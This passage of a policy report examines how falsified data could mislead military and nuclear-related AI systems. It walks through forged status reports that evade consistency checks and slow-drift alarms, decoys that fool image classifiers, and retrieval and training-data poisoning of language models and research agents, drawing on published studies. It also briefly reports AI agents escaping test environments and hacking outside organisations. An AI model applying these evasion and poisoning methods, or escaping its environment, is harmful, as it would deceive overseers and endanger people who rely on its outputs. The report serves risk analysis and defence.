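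The forgery does not have to be perfect, because honest reports never fit exactly and τ has to be above zero. If late paperwork typically makes each report wrong by about one missile, and headquarters accepts a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, the standard calculation puts τ at about 2. An attacker who controls only the first base's report could then lower it from 10 to 7. The residual would be 1.7, too small to raise an alarm, and the estimate would be 8 and 15. *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks Using the Autoencoder Approach* (2020) gives the general condition that a false addition that does not equal Hc still passes if the residual stays at or below the threshold.

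Liu and colleagues also worked out how many reports an attacker needs. With m reports and n unknown quantities, an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 reports can always carry out some undetectable attack. In the missile example, any two of the three reports are enough. Someone who controlled both bases' reports but not the total could move six missiles from one base to the other on paper, but could not make any disappear.

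An attacker can mislead a sound model of a large system by falsifying a small fraction of the reports, because each quantity the model estimates affects only a few of them. When Liu and colleagues simulated a standard test power grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker usually needed to change only 10 meter readings to put a chosen error into the estimate of one chosen quantity.

These attacks are harder to carry out than the algebra implies. The attacker needs the grid's current layout, which changes with every repair and outage and which normally only the control centre has. Many of the meters are in guarded substations. Liu and colleagues also used a simplified linear model of the grid and accept that experienced operators might notice something odd. In a more realistic nonlinear model, the false values the attacker must add to the readings depend on the grid's current state as well as its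 layout. Later work has reduced how much the attacker needs to know. *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* (2021) describes an attack on the nonlinear model that doesn't require the grid's technical parameters.

Missile counts are easier to forge in one respect, because a forger doesn't need secret engineering data to know that a total should equal the sum of its parts.

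### A country's own forces

In the example, headquarters counted the missiles separately. If its software instead adds up what the bases send, changing the first report to 4 also changes the total to 18. The attacker then needs to alter only one report, and the residual will always be zero. A commander would therefore need to know which numbers are observations and which are calculated or copied from others before relying on a consistency check.

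A project like the proposed Minuteman III maintenance agent would draw on several systems. If some of them hold copies of one technician's entry, their agreement is not evidence that the entry is true. If they hold separate records, an attacker has to falsify more of them to produce the same agreement.

An attacker can overstate readiness in the same way, for example by changing the first report to 14 and the total to 28. Overstatement may go undetected for longer than understatement. Headquarters will probably telephone the base or send a repair team if it believes that six working missiles have failed, but until the next test it has no reason to check four broken missiles that it believes are working. The Stuxnet malware similarly hid its sabotage of Iranian centrifuges by showing operators normal readings.

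False records can also mislead maintenance forecasts. Suppose a model has correctly learned that a type of battery lasts about 1,000 days. If one battery is 950 days old, the model should predict that it has about 50 days left. But if a false entry shows that a technician replaced it 100 days ago, the model will predict about 900. The spare-parts store would then have one more battery than the false entry implies, so a careful attacker would also alter the stock record.

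False fault reports would have the opposite effect. The model might predict that many missiles were about to fail, and technicians might take working missiles off alert to inspect them, which would make the false shortage partly real. According to an article from the Army War College, trust in decision support for maintenance and logistics can rest on the provenance and quality of the data, among other things. That is reasonable, but a false entry can still come from a genuine technician's account.

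### An opponent's preparations

An opponent may be able to mislead strategic warning without breaking into any system. It owns the launchers that satellites photograph and the radios that listening stations pick up, so it can present false evidence to the sensors. The resulting images are authentic pictures of a staged scene, so even a perfect record of their origin would not expose the deception.

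Suppose an opponent has 12 mobile launchers, which normally sit in the open at their garrison. It could hide a dispersal by driving six out under cover and leaving six decoys in their place. A model that counts launchers in satellite images would still find 12 at the garrison.

To fake a dispersal, the opponent could put six decoys at sites in the countryside, move six real launchers indoors, and transmit the radio traffic that six dispersed units would normally produce. If the real ones stayed outside, analysts would count 18 launchers and suspect decoys. The deception works like the two-base attack, but uses physical objects instead of altered numbers.

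Camouflage and decoys fooled human analysts long before AI, but a model adds problems of its own. If its only categories are "launcher" and "empty ground", it will probably label a good decoy as a launcher. The decoy only has to reproduce the features the model relies on, which may not be the ones an experienced analyst would check. If the software passes on a count without the image, the people who receive it can't notice that the launchers look wrong. But software can also compare far more images than people can, and could pick out a supposed launcher that has not moved or warmed up for a month.

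The opponent has difficulties too, because it has to guess which signs the other side watches, know when the satellites pass over, and keep the scene consistent for all of them. It also usually cannot see whether the deception has worked. A third country trying to make another country appear to be preparing an attack would find this much harder, because it would not have that country's launchers. It would have to forge signals, as people have done with ships' broadcast positions, or tamper with the data.

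In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue that the spread of AI analysis makes corrupting data a military strategy in its own right. They note that Russia, China and Israel, like the United States, are adopting AI decision support, so several countries could both deceive others and be deceived themselves.

### False documents in a briefing

If a language model writes the briefing, an attacker can mislead it through the documents it retrieves. Retrieval software typically converts the user's question and every stored document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then selects the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. A planted document therefore has to be close enough in meaning to the question for the software to select it, and convincing enough to change the model's answer.

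In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) planted five false texts per question in a store of 2,681,468 genuine ones. On one set of general-knowledge questions, the model gave the attacker's answer 97 per cent of the time. The attacker could not read the store or query the model, but did need to know the question. The software normally retrieved only five texts for each question, so the planted ones could fill every place. The size of the store gave little protection because texts about other subjects never reached the model.

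That figure overstates the attack's success against many real systems, which add a reranker, a second model that examines the retrieved texts more closely and reorders them. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* that a reranker cut the same attack's success rate from 72.6 to 34.8 per cent. They also tested the attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which plants only one text per question. For a version that presented the true answer as out of date, the reranker cut the success rate from 85.8 to 3.0 per cent.

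Yang, Liang and colleagues then rewrote the false texts to suit the reranker, which brought the success rate back up to 72.2 per cent. With only one planted text per question, the rate was 58.6 per cent, though it was 31.6 per cent on a set of web-search questions. These results are for an attacker who has a copy of the reranker. Without a copy, an attacker who planted five texts per question succeeded 63.0 per cent of the time on the general-knowledge questions.

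Several planted documents can also look like independent confirmation. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they may be detectable because they resemble each other too closely. In 896 of 900 cases, the false documents were closer in meaning to one another than to the genuine ones. But honest intelligence reports that all derive from one intercepted message would probably look alike too, so a filter that removed such groups might discard a real warning. An attacker can also divide a false claim between documents. In *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two planted documents, each harmless on its own, misled a Gemini model on 88.0 and 90.3 per cent of questions in two tests. A much smaller model was less susceptible because it often failed to connect the two documents.

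A single misleading document can still lead a research agent to a false conclusion, even though the agent runs many searches and can compare sources before writing a long report. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 research tasks in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* No report reached the false conclusion without misleading documents, but an average of 54.7 per cent did after one was added. Adding more made little difference. The risk rose sharply when the document arrived just before the agent wrote its report, which is worrying for a briefing prepared in a hurry from the latest messages.

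Five models had already examined all these documents and judged every one false. Three of those models also powered most of the agents. They could recognise the falsehoods when asked to check a document, but often missed them while writing a report. This makes the problem look more fixable than if the models could not tell at all. Even so, instructing agents to verify evidence and having a second agent check the report reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

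An attacker may not need to know the exact question an AI agent will be asked. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that agents retrieve the same few public pages for many questions on a topic. They simulated adding as few as 13 words to one such page to promote something fictitious, such as a restaurant. When the search returned the altered text, 38 to 51 per cent of the agents' reports mentioned the fictitious item.

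The evidence is mixed on how much an attacker gains by planting more false documents. The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that coordinated false evidence works much better than a single false page, which other evidence often dilutes because modern agents follow up and cross-check. Zhu and colleagues, however, found almost no benefit from extra documents. The difference may come from the agents tested or from how the researchers inserted the documents.

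A model that resists hidden commands may still be misled by a false report. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), instructions planted in the material an agent read succeeded about 66 per cent of the time against GPT-5.2, but 9.5 to 12.5 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.6. A model can learn to ignore commands in documents, but a false report that three submarines have left port contains no command, so the model has to judge whether it is true.

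None of these experiments used intelligence reports or a closed government document collection. Most used questions with short answers that anyone can look up, and an outsider would find it much harder to plant a document in a classified system or to test whether the attack worked. But the military case could be worse in another way, because the survey found that falsehoods are most dangerous when they are hard to verify, and states keep readiness information secret. Hershkovitz adds that the person who uses the output may never see the original manipulation. A leader would read a fluent paragraph about submarines, with no sign that it rested on one doubtful port report.

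### What the attacker needs

The requirements differ a good deal from case to case:

| False picture | What the attacker must know | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
| A country's own missiles appear more or less ready than they are | Which records headquarters compares | A base's report, and any separate record that would contradict it |
| A maintenance forecast is too good or too bad | Which entries the model uses | Those entries, and the related stock or test records |
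| An opponent's forces appear to disperse, or to stay at home | Which signs analysts watch, and when | The forces themselves, plus decoys and radios |
| A briefing repeats a false document | The likely topic, and for some attacks the exact question | At least one document that the search will return |

An opponent has the easiest access when it stages its own dispersal, since everything it needs is on its own territory. Falsifying another country's status reports probably requires an insider or a deep intrusion into its networks. The difficulty of retrieval poisoning depends mostly on whether the store takes in public material.

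### Slow changes

Many systems also compare each report with earlier ones, so a sudden change would attract attention even if all the reports agreed. An attacker can avoid this by changing the false reports gradually.

Suppose software compares each week's count of ready missiles at the first base with the average of the previous four weeks, and raises an alarm if they differ by more than 3. The count has been 10 for months. If an attacker changes it to 4 in one step, the difference is 6 and the alarm sounds. If the attacker instead lowers it by one a week, it reaches 4 after six weeks without raising an alarm, because the average also falls and the difference never exceeds 2.5. The attacker would still have to lower the headquarters total at the same rate to keep the residual at zero.

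Engineers cannot have the system reject every report of gradual change, because real equipment changes gradually. Batteries weaken, seals age and sensors lose their calibration. A system that treated every slow decline as an attack would raise so many alarms that people would stop responding to them. Regular retraining makes a false decline even harder to detect, because the model learns to treat it as normal.

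Comparing the count with a fixed reference would catch this attack. If inspectors counted 10 ready missiles two months ago, a report of 4 is a large change. But genuine wear could produce the same gap, so someone would have to inspect the missiles. The slow approach also requires the attacker to keep access for six weeks without being discovered and to hope that no inspector visits. It is therefore little use to an attacker who starts only a few days before a crisis.

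An opponent could do the same with its own launchers by sending out one or two more on each exercise than on the last. By the time all 12 left the garrison together, a model that had adjusted to the earlier exercises might classify the departure as routine.

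## How could corrupted data reach a nuclear-related system?

The most protected parts of nuclear command have few connections to the outside world, but the intelligence and maintenance tools around them have many. An attacker could get false data into those tools in several ways, which differ in the access they require and the information they could distort.

| Route | What the attacker needs | What it could affect |
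|---|---|---|
| Public data and pretrained models | A web page or file that developers collect for training | Models that help with intelligence analysis or maintenance |
| Contractors and software suppliers | Entry to a company's network or to a platform it runs | Status reports, logistics and any model the company builds |
| Labelling staff and other insiders | A job with access, or the account of someone who has one | Training labels and maintenance records |
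| Sensors with both conventional and nuclear roles | Decoys or transmitters, or entry to a data link | Tactical and strategic warning |
| Open-source intelligence | A social media account, or a firm that sells data | Strategic warning |

### Public data and pretrained models

Developers often start with a pretrained model, which someone else has trained on a huge general dataset, and then fine-tune it on their own examples. If the original dataset was poisoned, the effects may persist after fine-tuning.

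In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider would get false examples into a large training dataset. Until then, most researchers had assumed that an attacker could alter the training data and had studied what would happen next.

Carlini and colleagues found that many image collections are lists of web addresses and captions, from which each developer downloads the pictures later. When the owner of a website stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the old address. The list keeps the old caption. If that caption is "lorry on a forest road" and the new picture shows a mobile missile launcher, every later download includes a mislabelled launcher. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images.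 For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02 per cent of any of the ten collections they studied, and at least 0.79 per cent of the most vulnerable one.

Wikipedia had a different weakness. Developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and the snapshot software visited articles in a predictable order. An attacker could change an article just before the software reached it, and the false text would stay in the snapshot even if editors corrected the live page within minutes, as they usually do.

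Six of the ten collections have since adopted integrity checks, which use a short code calculated from each file to show whether anyone has changed it. These checks stop attacks that use expired domains, but a picture that was already false when the maintainers listed it would still pass. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a collection of this size.

Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents can be enough for a simple backdoor, so an attacker may need far fewer false items than Carlini and colleagues' percentages implied.

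*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also now runs commercial frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, on classified systems. Companies train these models partly on public web text, so a false document posted online could influence a model on a classified network that the person who posted it cannot access.

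Aiming that influence would be difficult because the attacker has to guess which model the military will use. By September 2026, after a contract dispute, the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work off Anthropic's models. Users of Maven, a system for intelligence analysis and targeting, had switched to OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. An attacker who had spent years gaining access to one company's private training data could have lost the benefit of that work. Poisoned public text might also have reached the new models, since rival companies collect much of the same web text, but it would still have to get past each company's filters and its effect would have to survive later training.

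### Contractors and software suppliers

Hackers broke into Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud computing platform, in 2026, according to Reuters (*Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, The Straits Times, 2026). The platform holds applications for command and control, logistics and personnel, and runs on four companies' cloud services. DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026) adds that the hackers got in earlier in the year and that the Air Force discovered them only during a recent upgrade. The hackers reached the control plane, the software that manages everything else on the platform.

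Nobody has publicly identified the hackers, and Reuters could not establish whether they stole anything. The Associated Press reported that they did not compromise classified or mission-critical systems. There is no public report that they altered records or affected nuclear forces. The breach is relevant here because such access could in theory let intruders check the status of military aircraft, according to Inquisitr's *Hackers breach US Air Force's Cloud One platform, Reuters reports* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story. An intruder who could also change those records could falsify status reports without access to a launch system.

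The Air Force is also putting more of its readiness data in one place. DefenseScoop's *Air Force awards $100M production deal for AI-enabled readiness platform* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the service announced a $100 million contract for a single AI-enabled platform to replace separate systems for aircrew scheduling, training and readiness. This is a general system, but the Air Force's crews include those who fly nuclear bombers.

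The proposed Minuteman III agent would do something similar for missile maintenance. It would start with unclassified data, so an attacker might corrupt the records on an unclassified network before anyone copied them to a secret one. Keeping the records in 60 disconnected systems is inefficient, but it stops an intruder who reaches one system from altering the other 59.

In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, an Atlantic Council study of military AI in general, Kunertova (2026) considers attacks on predictive maintenance comparatively unlikely. But the experts Kunertova consulted expected adversaries to spy on suppliers' private laboratories. A successful spy could learn how a model works and what data it trains on, and many of the most efficient poisoning attacks require this knowledge.

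The military may have trouble noticing a problem inside a supplier's product. In 2025 the US Army warned that a battlefield communications system from Palantir and Anduril was a "black box" in which it could not tell whether unauthorised users were accessing applications and data. The Brennan Center, in *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), reports that the Army has apparently dealt with the problem since, and asks whether other systems have similar weaknesses.

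### Labelling staff and other insiders

An insider already has access that an outsider might spend months trying to get. For example, someone who labels observations for the missile-base classifier could mark ten preparations that score 8 as "routine". This would raise the routine average from 2 to 2.6 and the threshold from 5 to 5.3. The earlier attacker, who could invent observations with a score of 12, had a larger effect, but each of the insider's false labels looks like an ordinary mistake.

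Isolating a network also does nothing to stop a maintenance technician from recording a repair that never happened.

An insider can help an attacker without being disloyal. In Kunertova's interviews and workshop, experts rated people as the most vulnerable part of military AI, ahead of data, algorithms and computing hardware, partly because attackers can trick them into giving up passwords. This is expert opinion rather than a count of incidents, but it is plausible because stealing one technician's password is much easier than reconstructing the design of a secret network.

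### Sensors with both conventional and nuclear roles

Conventional and nuclear systems are entangled, which gives corrupted data another route into nuclear-related systems. An infrared satellite that watches for nuclear missiles can also detect conventional ones, and crews defending an air base may rely on its data.

In a conventional war, an opponent has ordinary military reasons to interfere with those sensors. It might blind a radar so that its aircraft can get through, or create false tracks so that the defenders waste interceptors. A jammer or decoy within the sensor's range can do some of this without hacking. But if the software that receives the false tracks also sends data to nuclear warning centres, the opponent has corrupted nuclear information, perhaps without intending to.

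Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, includes this entanglement among 21 ways cyber operations could raise the risk of nuclear escalation. A state whose shared networks are attacked might think a nuclear strike is about to follow. It might also fear that it will soon be unable to use its own nuclear weapons, or that it is losing its chance to destroy the opponent's. Lindsay is concerned with what the victim infers from the attack. Corrupted data would make that inference even less reliable, because the victim would be judging the opponent's intentions partly from information the opponent had altered.

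### Open-source intelligence

Intelligence agencies also use material that anyone can see or buy. Maven searches information from satellites, drones, commercial data brokers and social media, according to the Brennan Center. An attacker could post fabricated videos of missile convoys on social media from a dozen accounts without breaking into any system.

This route threatens strategic warning far more than tactical warning, because a warning crew would not mistake a video for a missile launch. Lindsay thinks propaganda and agitation on social media could destabilise a nuclear crisis if they confused assessments of the enemy's intentions. A third party might even try to persuade one nuclear state that another was about to attack, though Lindsay points out that it is hard to see what anyone would gain from starting a nuclear war.

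Analysts know that social media is unreliable and can check a reported convoy against satellite images. They are less likely to catch a false post if a software summary omits its source, or if fewer separate tools are used to examine the evidence. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. Those systems might have produced conflicting results about a false report, which could have prompted someone to check it again.

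### How hard is it to get in?

The systems that detect launches and carry nuclear orders are much harder targets than a cloud platform or a social media feed. Lindsay argues that an attacker would need lengthy reconnaissance, experts on the target country's equipment, and an idea of how the staff would respond when something went wrong. Stuxnet took years to prepare and targeted only uranium enrichment. Lindsay expects the command system of a working nuclear force to be even harder to attack.

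Isolated networks make it difficult for an attacker to send instructions to malicious software or find out what it has done. The equipment is also old and varied, so a method that works on one component may fail on another. Because the designs are secret, the attacker may not know which components matter.

Lindsay also stresses that commanders would want to test and rehearse an operation before relying on it. An attacker cannot do this properly without a copy of the target system. This is a particular problem for poisoning because its effects are hard to observe. A hacker who shuts down a server can usually see that it has stopped responding, but someone who poisons a model may not learn until a crisis, if ever, whether the developers threw out the false examples or later training weakened their effect. States also change their systems in wartime and switch to reserve modes, so access gained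 in peacetime may no longer work.

Because of these difficulties, Lindsay expects operations against nuclear command to come mainly from other nuclear powers, which have the intelligence services to attempt them and other forces to fall back on if they fail.

Some of the barriers have weakened since 2019. The United States is modernising its nuclear command system, as Agahi notes, and digital replacements for old equipment can give hackers more to attack. AI has also become much better at finding flaws in software. In September 2026 Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defences, warned that the number of zero-day vulnerabilities, which attackers can exploit before the software's maker has a fix, had risen tenfold. AI can also combine several minor flaws, which defenders once felt able to ignore, into a serious attack. Stanton said that the military had put off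 maintaining its networks for three decades, according to *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* (2026). The article also reports that several leading AI companies have disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments and hacked outside organisations.

AI helps attackers most with software they can obtain and study. That includes many commercial products, but probably not the custom software of a warning centre on an isolated network. The AI advances of 2026 therefore increase the danger mainly for contractors, logistics systems and intelligence tools. Defenders can use AI to find the same flaws, but they also have to install the repairs. Intruders can succeed without AI, and two specialists told DefenseScoop that the Cloud One hackers probably did.

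Commercial language models give an attacker another opening, but how large an opening depends on what the military connects them to. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work, offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. In September an official complained to Vincent about being unable to build agents there or use the portal inside an email inbox. With that restriction, a planted email would not reach the model unless somebody pasted it in.

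### Is this a new kind of vulnerability?

Kunertova argues that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability, but that interference does more harm once commanders depend on the software to understand a situation and act quickly. Most of the routes described here fit that argument, because spies, stolen passwords, decoys and planted rumours are all older than machine learning.

Poisoning public training data requires no breach of a classified network. A company collects the false text and trains a model on it, and the government then installs the model on the network. Conventional hackers can also avoid breaching an isolated network directly by corrupting a supplier's software update, which the customer may then carry onto the network and install.

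Data poisoning still differs from a corrupted software update in two ways. Hackers have to break into the supplier to corrupt an update, whereas someone who poisons public data may only need to publish it. An inspector can search an update for malicious code, but poisoning changes a model's weights, and nobody can reliably work out their effects by reading them. Checking that the weights match what the supplier delivered would not help if the supplier had unknowingly trained on false data. Kunertova's view holds for most attacks on military AI, but it understates this one, because a government could secure its own network perfectly and still install a poisoned model.

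Upstream poisoning gives an attacker little control. To make a model understate an opponent's submarine deployments, for example, the attacker would have to publish false text well before the crisis, without knowing which company's model the analysts would use or which reports they would give it. An insider who can edit those reports could choose the false number and the day it appeared, and would not need to poison a model.

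## Has anything like this happened?

There is no publicly documented case of this in nuclear command, and there seems to be no confirmed public case of a state poisoning the training data of any military AI in service.

This is only weak evidence that it has never happened. A victim might not notice, and both sides would have reasons to keep quiet. An early version of the Stuxnet malware existed by 2007, but security researchers did not identify Stuxnet until 2010. On the other hand, armed forces have only recently begun to use learned models for this kind of work, so attackers have had few to poison.

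Several past incidents resemble part of the danger, but none combines deliberate falsification, a learned model and nuclear forces:

| Case | Did anyone falsify information? | Did a learned model process it? | Did it concern nuclear warning or forces? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise data at NORAD, 1979 | No | No | Yes |
| Chip failure at NORAD, 1980 | No | No | Yes |
| Soviet satellite alarm, 1983 | No | No | Yes |
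| School strike in Minab, Iran, 2026 | No | Possibly, but it probably did not cause the error | No |
| Stuxnet, late 2000s | Yes | No | No, it sabotaged uranium enrichment |
| False warship positions, 2020–21 | Yes | Not as far as anyone knows | No |
| Pravda network, since 2022 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Soviet RYAN programme, 1980s | Partly, since officers passed on reports they doubted | No | Yes |

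### Errors without an attacker

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and several other American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Missile crews went on heightened alert, and air defence fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly, found that none had detected an attack, and ended the alarm after about six minutes.

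The exercise data looked convincing because it was designed to imitate an attack. It also entered the system after the sensor inputs, so several command centres saw the same false picture, and their agreement was not evidence that an attack was under way. Someone who broke into the warning computers could in principle insert false data in the same way on purpose.

On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command, which then controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines, then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing for no clear reason, the displays in different command centres did not match, and the sensors had detected no missiles. The fault recurred three days later.

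Engineers traced the problem to a cheap chip in the equipment that sent out warning messages. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The failing chip sometimes replaced a zero with a 2. Like most random errors, this produced inconsistent figures, whereas the forged reports in the example of the two missile bases agreed with each other.

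The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was more coherent. A satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, reported the warnings as a false alarm. He later said that a real American attack would not have started with only five missiles, that the satellite system was new, and that the radars had detected nothing. Most of the public story rests on Petrov's recollections, which appeared years later, so it is hard to know how his superiors would have reacted if he had reported a real attack.

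Petrov's reasoning worked because the false attack was smaller than he expected a real one to be. A forger who knew what Soviet officers expected could have shown them hundreds of missiles. The officers would still have had a reason to doubt the warning, because radar did not confirm it.

The strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, shows what can happen when no check catches false information, though the strike had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. An American cruise missile hit the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. Agahi reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

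The school had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that a wall had separated the two since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. American target records did not reflect the change. A preliminary military inquiry blamed outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Just Security.

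The military had the correct information, because an analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the strike. But The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times story, reports that investigators found a missed note and systems that did not communicate with each other. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) similarly reports that a surveillance tool picked up the changes but the findings never reached the target database.

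The targeting platform also had alerts for users to re-verify outdated intelligence. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, cites sources who said that senior commanders bypassed these alerts for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war.

The role of AI is less clear. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither report shows that the software selected the school.

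Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. A week later, Albergotti (2026) gave a fuller account in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, citing former officials and people familiar with the campaign. The base had probably been on a target list that people had compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Software that compares old and new satellite images might have caught the mistake, but it was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a comparison.

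Agahi nevertheless treats Minab as a case of relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. An analysis published by RUSI, a British defence institute, argues more narrowly that the fast targeting process removed the time when somebody would have checked how old the data was. By contrast, planners had confirmed every pairing of weapon and target before the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, though the analysis accepts that a few sites watched for years were an easier problem.

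This narrower argument fits the evidence about the bypassed alerts better, and it would hold even if no AI had touched the school's database entry. But the early accounts come mostly from anonymous officials, and the full findings have been delayed. Cohen reports that the investigator submitted an initial version in April and that US Central Command then held it. As of early July, the Pentagon had not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for its usual in-depth review. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would not release the findings until after the midterm elections.

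President Trump suggested without evidence that images of American missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated. The possibility of forgery can also give officials a reason to dismiss genuine evidence.

No enemy tampered with the Minab data, but a forged entry in the target database could have looked just like the outdated one. An attacker might not need to forge anything, since blocking a correction would have the same effect.

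### Deliberate falsification outside nuclear command

Armed forces were deceiving computerised sensor networks long before machine learning. During the Vietnam War, the US Air Force used computers to process data from sensors in the jungles of Laos, hoping to find North Vietnamese supply convoys. According to a Carnegie Endowment paper (2025), the project was "at best, mildly successful" and enemy forces easily spoofed it.

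Stuxnet worked inside the target's own equipment. Ralph Langner, a German security specialist who analysed the code, found that one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. It replayed them in a loop while it tampered with centrifuge pressure, so the operators' screens looked normal and the automatic protection system did not react. A later version changed the centrifuges' speed and may have destroyed about 1,000 of them. The United States and Israel reportedly built Stuxnet, but neither has acknowledged it.

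This is the closest known precedent for falsifying a country's status reports. It shows that a capable state can get false readings into an isolated, heavily guarded facility and keep them there for some time. But replaying old readings works best on a machine that is supposed to run steadily. Missile forces change their posture in a crisis, so a recording from a quiet week would soon contradict the orders headquarters had just sent.

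Forging the position of another country's ships can be far easier. Ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which does not verify the sender. In June 2021, public AIS data showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate leaving Odesa at night and approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. But live webcams showed both ships still moored in Odesa.

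Bjorn Bergman, a data analyst who worked with the monitoring group Global Fishing Watch, found false tracks for about 100 warships from more than a dozen countries, starting in 2020. Satellite images showed empty water at some of the reported positions. Nobody has publicly established who created the tracks or why.

The false track near Sevastopol was plausible. Four days later HMS Defender did sail close to Crimea, and Russia said its forces had fired warning shots. The track faked a warship's approach, which is the sort of sign that strategic warning depends on. But there is no public evidence that any navy believed the false tracks or changed its posture because of them. Navies have radar and do not need to rely on public AIS data, although an AI tool that collects open-source intelligence might take in the false tracks.

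The Pravda network is the only one of these cases that clearly involves learned models. Its websites, most of them set up after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages and attract few human readers. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated that the network was publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year, and suggested that it might be aimed at the software that collects text for language models rather than at people.

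Researchers disagree about how well this works. In 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on false claims that the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time. A later study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* tested four chatbots and found that only 5 per cent of answers repeated the disinformation, while 8 per cent referred to the network's sites. The chatbots referred to those sites mainly when asked about subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered, and such outlets publish very little about the readiness of nuclear forces.

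The difference may come largely from the choice of questions. Neither study shows that the articles changed any model's weights, because a chatbot that searches the web can find the sites while it is answering. That would be retrieval poisoning if the network's operators intended it, but their intention is also an inference, since flooding the web might simply be a cheap way to reach search engines.

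### Readiness indicators distorted from within

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, ordered Soviet intelligence to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The programme was called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Officers abroad had to watch for things like lights burning late in government ministries, blood drives, and unusual movements by political leaders.

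Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that officers there did not believe an attack was coming but reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them. He said Moscow then took the reports as evidence that the danger was real and asked for more.

Suppose ten stations each see ten alarming signs and ten reassuring ones, but report only the alarming ones. Headquarters receives 100 alarming reports and no reassuring ones. Every report may be accurate, and the stations may never have spoken to each other, but their reports agree because they all answered the same request.

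The KGB also built a computer model, described in a 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (declassified in 2015). The model combined about 40,000 weighted factors into a measure of Soviet power, with American power set at 100. Its operators thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60 and dangerously weak below 40. By 1984 the result was 45.

People chose those weights, so nobody could have poisoned the model through training data. The danger came from the information fed into it and from how precise its output looked. A leader who saw a score of 45, five points above the critical level, could not tell how much of the decline reflected events and how much reflected the assumptions or habits of the people supplying the data.

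Historians still disagree about how much RYAN mattered. Simon Miles argued in 2020 that the programme was far from fully working during the supposed war scare of 1983. Much of the evidence about biased reporting comes from Gordievsky. No foreign adversary corrupted the data, but one could have exploited the system by staging ambiguous signs for officers who already needed something to report.

### Plans to attack an opponent's AI

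Military writers in China and the United States have discussed corrupting an opponent's AI. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) calls this "counter-AI warfare". PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, sets out an approach that attacks an opponent's data, algorithms and computing power together, according to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*. Attacks on data include planting corrupted examples, and using coatings and emitters to make one vehicle look like another to radar, cameras and heat sensors. A 2024 study by PLA researchers also lists data pollution and backdoors.

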